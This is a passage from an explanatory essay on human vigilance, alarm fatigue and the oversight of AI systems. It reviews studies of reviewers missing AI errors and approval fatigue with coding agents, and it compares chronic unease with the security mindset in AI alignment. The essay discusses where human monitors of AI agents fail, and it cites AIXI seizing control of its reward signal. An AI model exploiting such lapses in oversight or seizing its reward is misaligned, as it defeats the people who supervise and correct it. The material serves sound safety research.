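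It is hard to separate depletion from boredom by changing how busy the display is, partly because a busier display is both more work and more interesting. In a cleaner test, some people would rest halfway through a watch while others switched to a different task that was just as demanding. Only the rest should restore watchers who are depleted, but either break should restore those who are bored. Mackworth's telephone call gives some support to the boredom explanation, since answering the phone is not much of a rest.

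Klein and Feltmate doubt that a single explanation will ever be enough. The choice between the two accounts may not matter much for planning shifts, because both support short watches with interruptions. Feedback also helps. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* reports an 18-minute experiment in which sensitivity fell by 1.09 standard deviations without feedback and by 0.40 with it.

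### The low-prevalence effect

People also miss rare things when they can look for as long as they like. Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues showed this in 2005 with simulated X-ray images of baggage. Unlike Mackworth's pointer, the images stayed on the screen until the person decided to move on. People missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the bags contained one, and 30 per cent when only one bag in a hundred did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people searching for rare targets look at fewer of the objects in each image and decide sooner that nothing is there.

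*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found this effect in trained radiologists and American airport screeners. In ordinary breast screening, only three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Karla Evans and her colleagues added 50 mammograms showing cancer, and 50 without, to the ordinary work of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12 per cent.

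*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives a much worse figure for baggage screeners, who missed up to 95 per cent of the weapons and fake bombs that undercover agents tried to get through American checkpoints as a test. Some of those misses came from failed body searches and good hiding places, so we can't tell from the figure how much rarity contributed.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report finding one (a stricter criterion, with an effect size of 1.80), but their ability to tell targets from distractors (their sensitivity) did not reliably change. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. The true effect may be smaller than 1.80, because smaller studies tended to report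 larger effects and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had enough data to include.

The effect was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, even though feedback helps people watching for signals over time. Caruso and colleagues suggest that when targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people become more convinced that there never is. A company gets similar feedback from a long run of inspections that find nothing.

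People without feedback sometimes do the opposite. When Levari and colleagues made one category rarer in a sorting task, participants began to include borderline items that they would previously have left out. This resembles the attention to small faults that Weick and Sutcliffe call preoccupation with failure. But researchers have not reliably found this widening in visual search, where removing feedback mostly weakens the usual tendency to miss rare targets.

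Mind wandering may explain much of the rest. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 60 people each searched for a letter T among Ls 1,420 times. The T was present in 10 per cent of searches for one group and 50 per cent for the other. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. This supports the understimulation account, though the evidence relies on people's reports of their own thoughts. Participants also received no feedback, so the experiment may have left out much of the shift in criterion that Caruso and colleagues describe.

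Adding a second person does not always help. Wolfe and his colleagues tried seven ways to reduce the effect, including having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also produced more false alarms. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports experiments with people who label images to train AI systems. Combining several people's judgements usually reduced misses, but not in a condition with rare targets where individuals already missed more than half of them. This is because a majority vote can increase misses when each person misses most targets. If three people each miss 30 per cent of targets independently, the majority misses about 22 per cent, but if each misses 60 per cent, the majority misses about 65 per cent.

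### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Much industrial monitoring is now supervision of automatic equipment, which makes failures even rarer and gives the operator less to do. Automation complacency is the tendency to check a machine too little because it has been reliable. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained it in terms of attention. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarizes their finding as people giving less attention to automated channels, mostly when other tasks compete for their time. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

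Checking a reliable machine less often is partly sensible. If a machine makes one mistake in 1,000 decisions and each check takes two minutes, a person who catches every mistake needs about 33 hours to find one, and a person who misses half of them needs about 67. People with other work to do will feel that this time is wasted, and they are usually right. They become complacent when they check less than the possible harm justifies, but an operator who sees only correct decisions can't tell when that happens.

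Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, tried to separate this disengagement from the effects of a long watch. Twelve people supervised a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes and judged whether each of its changes followed a rule. The changes came between 8 and 92 seconds apart. People reacted more slowly after a long wait, even after the researchers accounted for time spent in the session. The small sample leaves the size of the effect uncertain, but the result suggests that an operator who has had nothing to do can be slow to respond even at the start of a shift.

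A failure gets people's attention, though perhaps not for long. In *How Can I Trust You?*, a 2025 driving experiment, trust in the automation fell after a failure but was already rising again ten seconds after a second failure ended.

### Supervising AI systems

Companies and regulators often rely on a person to catch an AI system's mistakes. That person has to watch for rare errors that can look just like good work.

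In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 physicians and final-year medical students (38 per cent were students) classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in tests. Its advice was actually right in 90 per cent of the first ten cases, 60 per cent of the next ten, 50 per cent of the next ten and none of the last ten. The participants' accuracy fell from 81 to 58 per cent. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

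Half the physicians had to record their own judgement before they saw the AI's advice, which the researchers expected to protect them. In the last ten cases, this group was right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for the others. Their first judgements had not become less accurate during the experiment, but they lost confidence in them faster than they lost trust in the AI. They had evidence that something was wrong, but many seem to have blamed their own judgement. A real fault might develop more slowly, and hospital doctors have other information about their patients, so the figures themselves may not apply in a clinic.

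In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people working with an AI coding agent, which writes and edits programs on its own. Each participant supervised the agent through six small programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning one that passed the automatic checks. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there were results. In 79 per cent of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

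In two other tasks, failed checks made the defect obvious. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that immediately followed an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This looks like wariness fading after a single task without a defect. But the numbers are small, and overall, participants caught silent defects no more often after an obvious one than before.

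Participants caught 28 per cent of silent defects in the first half of the experiment and 51 per cent in the second, after the researchers showed them how their earlier solutions had done. Practice could also explain the improvement. Their confidence hardly changed. Their own reports of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide to whether they had caught a defect, since people who caught one silent defect and missed the other usually reported checking more thoroughly on the one they caught. They also spent almost twice as long on the tasks where they found the defect, 10.8 minutes against 5.8.

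Better displays may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people checking an AI agent that operates a computer. With the existing display, which listed the agent's steps, people missed small errors with large consequences. A new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their final accuracy.

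### Unease without constant watching

A company can't make itself safe by hiring people who never stop paying attention, because hardly anyone can. Training and exhortation don't help much, and neither does knowing that lives are at stake. The airmen over the Bay of Biscay knew that, and their attention still lapsed. If a safety plan depends on someone noticing a rare fault at any moment of an eight-hour shift, an uneasy manager should treat that person as one of several safeguards, and a weak one.

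She can put her unease to better use by deciding in advance when people will look and what they will look for. Suppose a relief valve can jam without anyone noticing, and a weekly test finds a jammed valve nine times in ten. If each test has the same chance of finding the jam, the valve will stay jammed for a little over four days on average before a test finds it. Nobody has to think about the valve between tests. But if the test cannot detect a certain kind of fault, it will miss that fault every week, so someone also has to ask from time to time what the test could not find.

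The low-prevalence effect also applies to scheduled checks. A technician who has ticked "no defect" 500 weeks in a row expects to tick it again. Requiring a pressure reading on the form instead of a verdict may help, because he can't supply the number without doing the test, though none of these experiments tested that. Supervisors can also ask about thoroughness rather than confidence. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, they would have learned a little by asking "Did you check this one more thoroughly than usual?" but almost nothing by asking "Are you confident?" *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, moving people between tasks, and planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them.

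All of this takes time and money, and most of the checks will find nothing. Wariness that lasts for years is still necessary, because someone will eventually point to 500 satisfactory tests and ask the manager why the plant needs another one.

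## When do too many warnings make people less wary?

People are bad at watching for rare events, so companies often install an alarm and have staff respond only when it sounds. But if the danger is rare, even a very accurate alarm will usually be wrong when it sounds, and people who keep responding to false alarms start to respond slowly or not at all. In hospitals this is called alarm fatigue.

Suppose a detector monitors 100,000 events, of which 10 are dangerous. It flags 99 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. That makes about 10 true alerts and 1,000 false ones, so less than 1 per cent of the alerts are real. In general, the share of alerts that are real is

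pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

where p is the share of events that are dangerous, H is the share of dangerous events the detector flags, and F is the share of harmless events it flags. When p is tiny, F matters far more than H. If the detector flagged every dangerous event, the share of real alerts would still be just under 1 per cent. If it wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of harmless events instead of 1 per cent, the share would rise to about 9 per cent. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, point out that most warnings can be false even when a detector is very sensitive and its threshold very strict.

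People who buy a detector for a rare danger may not expect most of its alerts to be false. Goodie and Fantino describe base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is. A manager who hears that a detector is 99 per cent accurate may expect 99 in 100 alerts to be real, and decide that it is broken when hardly any are. But each alert raises the chance of danger from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100, which may be ample reason to look.

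Designers could reduce false alerts by setting a stricter threshold, but they usually prefer to miss as few dangers as possible, which *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls the fail-safe approach. On the standard assumptions of signal detection theory, a stricter threshold on the same detector could cut false alerts from 1,000 to 100 while still flagging 94 per cent of dangerous events. If people answered every alert at the stricter setting, they would catch more dangers at the original setting only if they answered at least 95 per cent of its thousand or so alerts. Ugarov et al. (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, say that designers have had little guidance on how users weigh missed dangers against false alerts.

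### Alarms in intensive care

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five San Francisco intensive care units throughout March 2013. The units had 77 beds and produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, which the researchers put at 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes at each bed.

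Nurses with doctorates checked 12,671 alarms for six important kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and found that 88.8 per cent were false. A patient brushing his teeth could set off an alarm that sounded until someone silenced it. The monitors also correctly detected ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, in 168 cases, but 93 per cent of these episodes were too short to need treatment.

The study counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded to them. As an example of the possible consequences, Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died at an American hospital in 2010 after several alarms for a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

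*Joint Commission Alert Medical Device Alarm Safety in Hospitals* (2013), from the body that accredits American hospitals, lists 80 alarm-related deaths and 13 serious injuries. According to ECRI (2013), these were reported between January 2009 and June 2012, and such events are known to be under-reported. A Food and Drug Administration database had more than 560 alarm-related deaths over four years. Some of these deaths may not have involved alarm fatigue, because an alarm can also fail to sound or be too far away to hear.

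It is harder to show that fewer alarms would make nurses respond better. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* reports that researchers disagree about how to measure alarm fatigue and lack evidence on how strongly the number of alarms affects it. In *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a survey of 70 nurses at a German hospital, those who worked more than eight days a month reported no more alarm fatigue than those who worked fewer. But the sample was small, and nurses may not realize that they have stopped noticing alarms.

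Christopher Bonafide and his colleagues found more direct evidence by filming nurses at a children's hospital in Philadelphia. They reported in 2015 that nurses responded more slowly when there had been more alarms needing no action in the previous two hours. Responding more slowly may be partly sensible, since a patient with thirty false alarms in two hours probably has a loose electrode. Boston Medical Center cut audible alarms on a heart ward by 89 per cent by changing the default settings. Staff and patients were happier with the quieter ward, but this does not show whether nurses reached patients in danger any sooner.

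### The alarm flood at Milford Haven

Operators can also receive too many true alarms to use. On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, and operators spent about five hours trying to keep a unit running. The control system showed a valve as open when it was shut, and liquid built up behind it. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, or about one every two seconds. The explosion injured 26 people but killed nobody.

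*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a report by Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, lists too many alarms among the problems, along with displays that gave no overview of the process and an attempt to keep running a unit that should have been shut down. The plant really was in trouble, but even the most uneasy operator could not have read the alarms fast enough to find the few that mattered. The operators had not lost faith in their alarms after years of false ones.

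IChemE, the professional body for British chemical engineers, concludes that a plant should have no more alarms than its operator can effectively monitor, with a written response for each one. Industry guidance published in 1999 set limits of an average of one alarm every ten minutes in normal running and ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset. By that standard, one intensive care bed in San Francisco produced more alarms than a whole control room should. Requiring a written response may be more useful than the limits, because if an engineer can't say what the operator should do about an alarm, the plant probably doesn't need it.

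### Crying wolf and probability matching

In laboratory experiments, people respond to warnings more slowly, and sometimes not at all, when fewer of the warnings are true. Psychologists call this the cry wolf effect, after the fable of the shepherd boy whose false alarms taught the villagers to ignore him. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90 per cent of people answered alarms roughly as often as they expected them to be true. If they expected a quarter of the alarms to be true, they would answer about a quarter. The other 10 per cent answered either all of the alarms or none.

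This habit is called probability matching, and people also show it when there is no danger. *Probability Matching as a Computational Strategy Used in Perception* gives the example of a light that is green 70 per cent of the time and blue 30 per cent. Someone who guesses green 70 per cent of the time will be right in 58 per cent of cases (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 70 per cent for someone who always guesses green.

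For alarms that all sound alike, matching can't be the best policy either. By the cost threshold for precautions, either it is worth checking every such alarm or it isn't worth checking any. Matching also wastes most of what a sensitive detector can do, as becomes clear if we apply it to the detector above:

| Harmless events wrongly flagged | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Dangerous events caught, out of 10 |
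|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 1% | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9% | 0.9 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 50% | 4.9 |

In the top row, the detector flags 99 per cent of the dangerous events, but people act on only about 1 per cent of them. The second figure is probably too low for most workplaces, because people don't choose at random which alarms to answer. A nurse who can see a patient brushing his teeth has a good reason to ignore his alarm and answer another.

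A person who ignores alarms may still worry about the danger. A nurse who distrusts a monitor, for example, may check her patients more often. The harm comes when she ignores the alarm and doesn't check the patient either, and on a busy ward she may not have time to check.

### When the warnings come from people

One might expect a manager who raises a concern about everything to have the same effect. Suppose she raises 40 concerns in a year and two of them are serious. If her director investigated only as many concerns as had proved serious, and picked two of the 40 at random, he would miss both serious ones about nine times in ten.

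But unlike a heart monitor, the manager can say how sure she is, give her reasons, and tell the director which four of the 40 he should look into this week. She can also record a minor fault without interrupting anyone. Reason wanted staff to report every near miss. That would cause alarm fatigue if each report went to the chief executive as an emergency, but analysts can sort the reports by severity instead, as they did at British Airways.

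There seems to be little research on managers who warn too often, but there is some on weather forecasters. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter reported in 2009 that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. But a false hurricane alarm in South Carolina in 1996 did little to discourage later evacuations. Perhaps people forgive a false warning more easily when they see on the news that a hurricane was nearby.

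It is also harder to tell whether a person's warning was false than whether a monitor's alarm was. If a plant has a 5 per cent chance of a major accident each year, it will more likely than not go ten years without one. An engineer who correctly warned of that risk every year may then seem to her colleagues to have been wrong ten times. If she had put the yearly chance at 90 per cent, her colleagues could reasonably have stopped believing her after three years without an accident, because the probability of that would have been only 1 in 1,000 if she were right.

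A warning is unjustified if the evidence did not support it when the person gave it. Even when a warning of an unlikely event is justified, the event usually won't happen. A manager who correctly warned of a 2 per cent risk of an explosion would be right to ask for a £1 million shutdown system, although 49 times in 50 there would be no explosion. A director who listened only to people whose warnings usually came true would never buy the system. If he did buy it and nothing exploded, he couldn't tell from that whether the warning had been unnecessary or the system had worked.

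A justified warning can tire people as much as an unjustified one. Listeners who only count disasters will lose patience with the engineer whether or not her 5 per cent estimate was correct. She can make this less likely by stating the probability and the period each time, so that nobody remembers her as saying the plant would explode. She should also say what would change her mind. If inspections keep finding the plant in better condition than she expected and she still says 5 per cent, that is a better reason for her colleagues to discount her warnings than the lack of an accident.

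### Approving the actions of AI agents

Many AI coding agents ask permission before they run a command. Each request is a kind of warning, and nearly all the commands are harmless. Anthropic makes one such agent, Claude Code, and its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. It reports that users accepted 93 per cent of the requests. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97 per cent.

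These approval rates alone show very little about how carefully users check. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly careful user approves 99.9 per cent of commands and a user who never looks approves 100 per cent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated reviewer at OpenAI also approved about 99 per cent of requests. Anthropic notes that the same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposed, so they do read some of what they are asked to approve. But people often reject a plan because they would prefer a different one, which has little to do with danger.

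Testing whether people are paying attention requires giving them a request they should refuse. Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task in which one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6 per cent) refused it. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, and the testers blocked only six that it had allowed.

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for those who had already answered 50 or more requests. This fits approval fatigue, although careless testers may also have got through more requests. But fatigue can't be the main explanation, because five in six failed to block the command even early on. Some may not have understood it. The testers were also working in a test environment, and developers might be more careful with their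 own files. Anthropic was using the results to argue that an automated check should replace most requests, which is another reason for an independent replication.

Surveys suggest that developers approve requests carelessly in their own work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. This fits poorly with Reason's view that information about incidents keeps people wary, but the heaviest users may both hear about more incidents and face more requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and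 sometimes skipping the review when they were in a hurry.

Other users turn the requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request did not explain what the command would do. For example, someone who approves "python3 setup.py" allows whatever is in that script, and reading the request more carefully would not reveal its contents. But users who turn requests off may still be watching the agent. According to The Decoder, new users of Claude Code let it run without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. Wu and colleagues cite usage data in which experienced users also interrupted the agent more often.

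*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to tell fatigue from justified trust. The study followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the second. Comments per review fell by 22 per cent from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

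Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. But the agents received updates during the study, so their code may have improved, and people comment less on code with fewer faults, however carefully they read it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality. Planted faults, like the dangerous command in Anthropic's test, would have helped distinguish habituation from a response to better code.

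Anthropic's automated check goes back to asking the user for approval after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. By the base-rate calculation, these requests should be much more likely to deserve attention than the ones they replace. They will also be rarer, so users will have less practice at answering them. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. They will do that better if each request shows what the command could destroy.

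## How does the security mindset in AI alignment compare with chronic unease?

The security mindset is the habit of asking how a system could be made to fail, and of trusting only designs whose safety rests on a small number of examined assumptions. For example, asking users to approve an AI agent's commands protects them only if they pay attention. A security specialist would therefore rather design the agent to limit the harm a careless click can do. Some researchers in AI alignment, who try to give AI systems goals that match what people want, have urged their colleagues to adopt this mindset. Like chronic unease, it means distrusting a system that seems to be working, but it developed among people defending computers against attackers.

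### Thinking about how things fail

In *The Security Mindset*, Bruce Schneier (2008) contrasts engineers, who think about how to make things work, with security professionals, who think about how to make them fail. His example is a toy ant farm that comes with a card instead of ants. The buyer writes an address on the card, and the company posts the ants there. Schneier's friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anyone he named.

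Schneier also describes a student who collected her car from a dealership by giving only her surname, and wondered whether a thief could do the same. She was taking a university course that tried to teach this way of thinking. Schneier suspects it is much harder to teach than cryptography, though he adds that anyone can practise it by looking at the world as an attacker would.

Security professionals dislike even harmless failures, such as one that lets someone post ants to a stranger. *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, gives the example of companies that sent automated emails from an address at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own. Somebody registered the domain and began to receive the replies, which included bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. A clever company might have foreseen this, but one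 that refused to use an address it didn't control would have been safe without foreseeing it.

Some engineers commented that they already think this way, because random events will eventually trigger most of the flaws in a large enough system. Another commenter gave an example of how an attacker differs from random events. If a program marks the start and end of an attachment with a random string of 32 bytes, the same string will practically never appear inside the attachment by accident. But if the program builds the string from the time and the machine's serial number, someone who knows both might predict it and plant a copy, with perhaps a 1 in 100 chance of success.

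### Ordinary paranoia and the deeper skill

In 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, wrote two dialogues about the security mindset. In the first, MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, he calls ordinary paranoia the easier half of this mindset. It means imagining attacks, including strange ones, and blocking each of them. The harder half is defending against mistakes in one's own assumptions.

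Suppose a computer keeps its users' passwords in a file. An ordinary paranoid imagines a thief reading it, so he encrypts the file and hides the key elsewhere on the disk. Then he imagines the thief finding the key, so he encrypts that too, and he could go on until he had hidden seven keys. The extra keys soon stop helping. Say, for illustration, that a thief has a 10 per cent chance of finding each key, and that there is also a 2 per cent chance of a flaw that lets her read the whole disk. She gets the passwords about 12 per cent of the time with one key and 3 per cent of the time with two. Five more keys only reduce this to about 2 per cent, because a thief who can read the whole disk finds them all. They could even make the passwords less safe, since the code that hides each key may contain a new flaw.

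A designer with the deeper skill is bothered by assuming that nobody will read the disk, so she stores no passwords. The computer puts each password through a one-way hash, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse, and keeps only the result. When a user logs in, the computer repeats the calculation on what he typed and compares the two results. A thief who reads the file still has no password to type. She protects the file anyway, in case someone has secretly broken the hash.

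Yudkowsky thinks a system's security rests on a story about why it is safe, and that this story should need as few assumptions as possible, though he grants that two true assumptions are better than one false one. He suggests, without much confidence, that people could learn the skill by writing their assumptions as plain facts that can be checked, avoiding words like "enough" and "too hard". For example, "nobody can guess the passwords" becomes "every password has at least 50 bits of randomness" and "no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses". If both are true, the attacker's chance of success is at most about 1 in 1,100. The second assumption needs its own support. If the system allows each connection one guess a second, an attacker who keeps up 300,000 connections for a month can make about 780 billion guesses, which is under the trillion assumed.

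They can still leave one out. Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, from a website where Yudkowsky and others wrote about alignment, describes a builder who locks a computer in a fortress and proves mathematically that its program answers every password with either "Yep" or "Nope". But the program compares passwords one character at a time and stops at the first mistake, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that begins correctly. A password of 20 lower-case letters has about 2 × 10²⁸ possibilities. An attacker who times the answers needs at most 520 different guesses, though she may have to repeat each one many times to measure the delay. The builder's proof was correct, but it covered only the content of the answers, not their timing.

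### From passwords to AI

Yudkowsky thinks that aligning a very capable AI is similar to securing a computer system, even if nobody attacks the AI, because any process that searches hard for particular outcomes can be dangerous. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of these made it misbehave, testing a billion random inputs a second would almost certainly not find one before the end of the universe. But something that understood the program and was looking for such an input might find one. An AI that searches for the best way to reach its goal could similarly find options its designers never considered.

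Arbital's main example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximizes a reward signal. Marcus Hutter, who devised it, imagined that its makers would train it to do what they wanted by controlling the signal. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by seizing control of the signal. AIXI would then be doing exactly what its specification required, not malfunctioning.

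Yudkowsky once discussed what would happen if an AI improved itself overnight while nobody was watching. The other person thought it was unlikely to improve that fast. Yudkowsky answered that programmers shouldn't have to guess. They could make the system suspend itself after a set amount of improvement until a person approved more, so its speed wouldn't matter. He would also rather require an operator's approval before the AI uses a new ability than rely on her to stop it in time. The AI then can't use the ability if she falls asleep, but the design gives no protection if she approves everything without looking.

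The Arbital article also argues that people should not count on outwitting something much cleverer than they are. The first defence should be an AI that doesn't want to hurt anyone, though locking it in a bunker may be a sensible extra precaution. Developers should ask whether the AI would still be safe if it knew everything and could do anything. Nobody can run such a test, so it can only guide an argument about the design.

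### Can an organization hire for it?

Yudkowsky's second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, is about an invented company whose drones will buy and sell goods in poor countries. An investor worries that people will trick the drones into handing over money. Mr Topaz, who runs the company, replies that of course nobody will program the drones to give money away. He plans to think about security after building a prototype.

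The security expert in the dialogue considers the project hopeless. Managers who lack the security mindset can't tell who has it, so they hire someone who talks gravely about risk. Many websites, for example, impress customers and investors by insisting on capital letters and numbers in passwords, but they accept "Password1!" and reject a long phrase that is much harder to guess. Even a good adviser would have to win an argument every time safety required giving something up, so the expert thinks that a person with the mindset must be at least a co-founder. Nobody can add security at the end, because every part that an attacker can reach, and every part those parts interact with, has to be robust. The expert guesses that doing this for a new kind of system adds two years or 50% to the development time, whichever is less. Yudkowsky gives no data for this estimate.

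He also thinks small improvements are wasted on projects that are very likely to fail. If the odds against success are a million to one, advice that improves them fivefold still leaves them at 200,000 to one. The same improvement would raise a 15 per cent chance of success to about 47 per cent.

One reader described a medical equipment company that did learn. It put a former software manager in charge of security, sent him to courses and hackers' conferences, and let him hire consultants, some of whom were a waste of money. After some years he could recognize and hire good people. This is a single anonymous story, but Yudkowsky's contrary example, Mr Topaz, is invented. The same reader knew of a second company that took the same route until its security staff left, fed up with having so little influence, as Yudkowsky would have predicted.

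Reason (1997) was more hopeful about safety culture, which he thought managers could build without anything like a religious conversion. He and Yudkowsky may both be right, since setting up a reporting system takes less talent than inventing a new defence.

### Five points of comparison

| | Chronic unease | Security mindset |
|---|---|---|
| Source of danger | Faults that combine by chance | Something that searches for weaknesses |
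| Who holds it | Ideally everyone, at every rank | A few specialists with power over the design |
| What a quiet record proves | Little, if accidents are rare | Almost nothing, unless capable attackers have tried |
| What it produces | Attention: reports, checks, questions | An argument for why the design is safe |
| How it fails | It fades, or turns into anxiety and ritual | The argument omits an assumption, or the precautions cost too much |

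The difference in the source of danger is not absolute. Arbital points out that NASA's programmers face no attacker, but would still fix a fault that could crash a space probe only when seven planets lined up. A kind of search also happens in ordinary companies. A manager looking for savings keeps testing which of a plant's defences she can weaken without anyone noticing, as with the pump seal that the crew replaced less and less often.

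A record without incidents is even weaker evidence of safety when the threat is an attacker rather than chance, because attackers can learn a new technique or wait until there is more to steal. *All Security Involves Trade-offs*, a reader's notes on Schneier's book *Beyond Fear*, gives the example of a house that has never been burgled. The owner can't tell whether many burglars tried and failed or none tried.

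An argument that a system is safe doesn't weaken with fatigue, as attention does, but it can stay on file long after it has stopped being true. For example, if a plant's safety depends on its gas detector, somebody still has to notice when the detector breaks.

Alignment researchers also know that attention fades. Arbital's *Valley of Dangerous Complacency* describes a self-driving car that makes the right decision 99 per cent of the time, so its driver has to take the wheel every day and stays alert. A second car is right 99.99 per cent of the time and needs her only once in 100 days, so she relaxes and eventually crashes. The second car is more dangerous only if she becomes more than 100 times as likely to miss an emergency. For example, if she misses one emergency in 1,000 in the first car and half of them in the second, she will crash about every 1,000 days in the first and every 200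 in the second. If she already misses more than one in 100 when alert, the second car is safer however little attention she pays.

Applying the security mindset can also cost more than the losses it prevents. One reader of the second dialogue, who had worked for a fraud-prevention consultancy, argued that companies may be right to accept a small, steady loss from fraud and ignore their security experts' more elaborate advice. In a comment on the Arbital article, a researcher who disagreed with MIRI similarly argued that some proposals for controlling AI would make it 100 times as expensive to run, or would work only if the technology developed in an unlikely way. He preferred to solve those problems first and apply the security mindset once there were practical designs to criticize. This order is reasonable if researchers can still change the designs by then, which Yudkowsky doubts.

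### Is chronic unease only ordinary paranoia?

Some chronic unease involves guarding against a particular danger that someone has imagined, as when the air traffic supervisor imagined fog and put a spare controller on duty.

But Reason (2000), in *Human error*, described high-reliability organizations as constantly preoccupied with the possibility of failure, including failures they had not yet imagined. He thought the best of them were always looking for "sneak paths", new ways for errors and latent conditions to combine and get past the defences. They took a local fault as a sign of a general weakness and reformed the system instead of just patching the fault. The programmers of OpenBSD, an operating system designed to be very secure, do something similar. They treat any bug that could crash the system as a security hole, even if nobody can see how to exploit it, because a crash shows that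 they were wrong about how their code behaves.

The security mindset and chronic unease overlap only partly. Someone looking for sneak paths still has to find them, while a designer with Yudkowsky's deeper skill tries to make the search unnecessary. Accident investigators sometimes do this too, as when Brian Toft recommended a spinal needle that would not fit a vincristine syringe, so that safety would not depend on a tired doctor reading the label. But most of the people Reason wrote about ran systems that someone else had designed, and they need to be wary because they can't change the design while they work, just as a nurse can't redesign a needle in the middle of a shift.

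### Is machine learning like computer security?

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks the comparison with security misleads people about modern AI. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (Pope, 2023), he points out that trained models tolerate changes that would ruin a conventional program or a rocket. Engineers can swap neighbouring layers of a model with little loss of performance, or train copies of it for different tasks and add the changes together. Reordering the steps of a cryptographic protocol, by contrast, usually produces nonsense or a serious security flaw.

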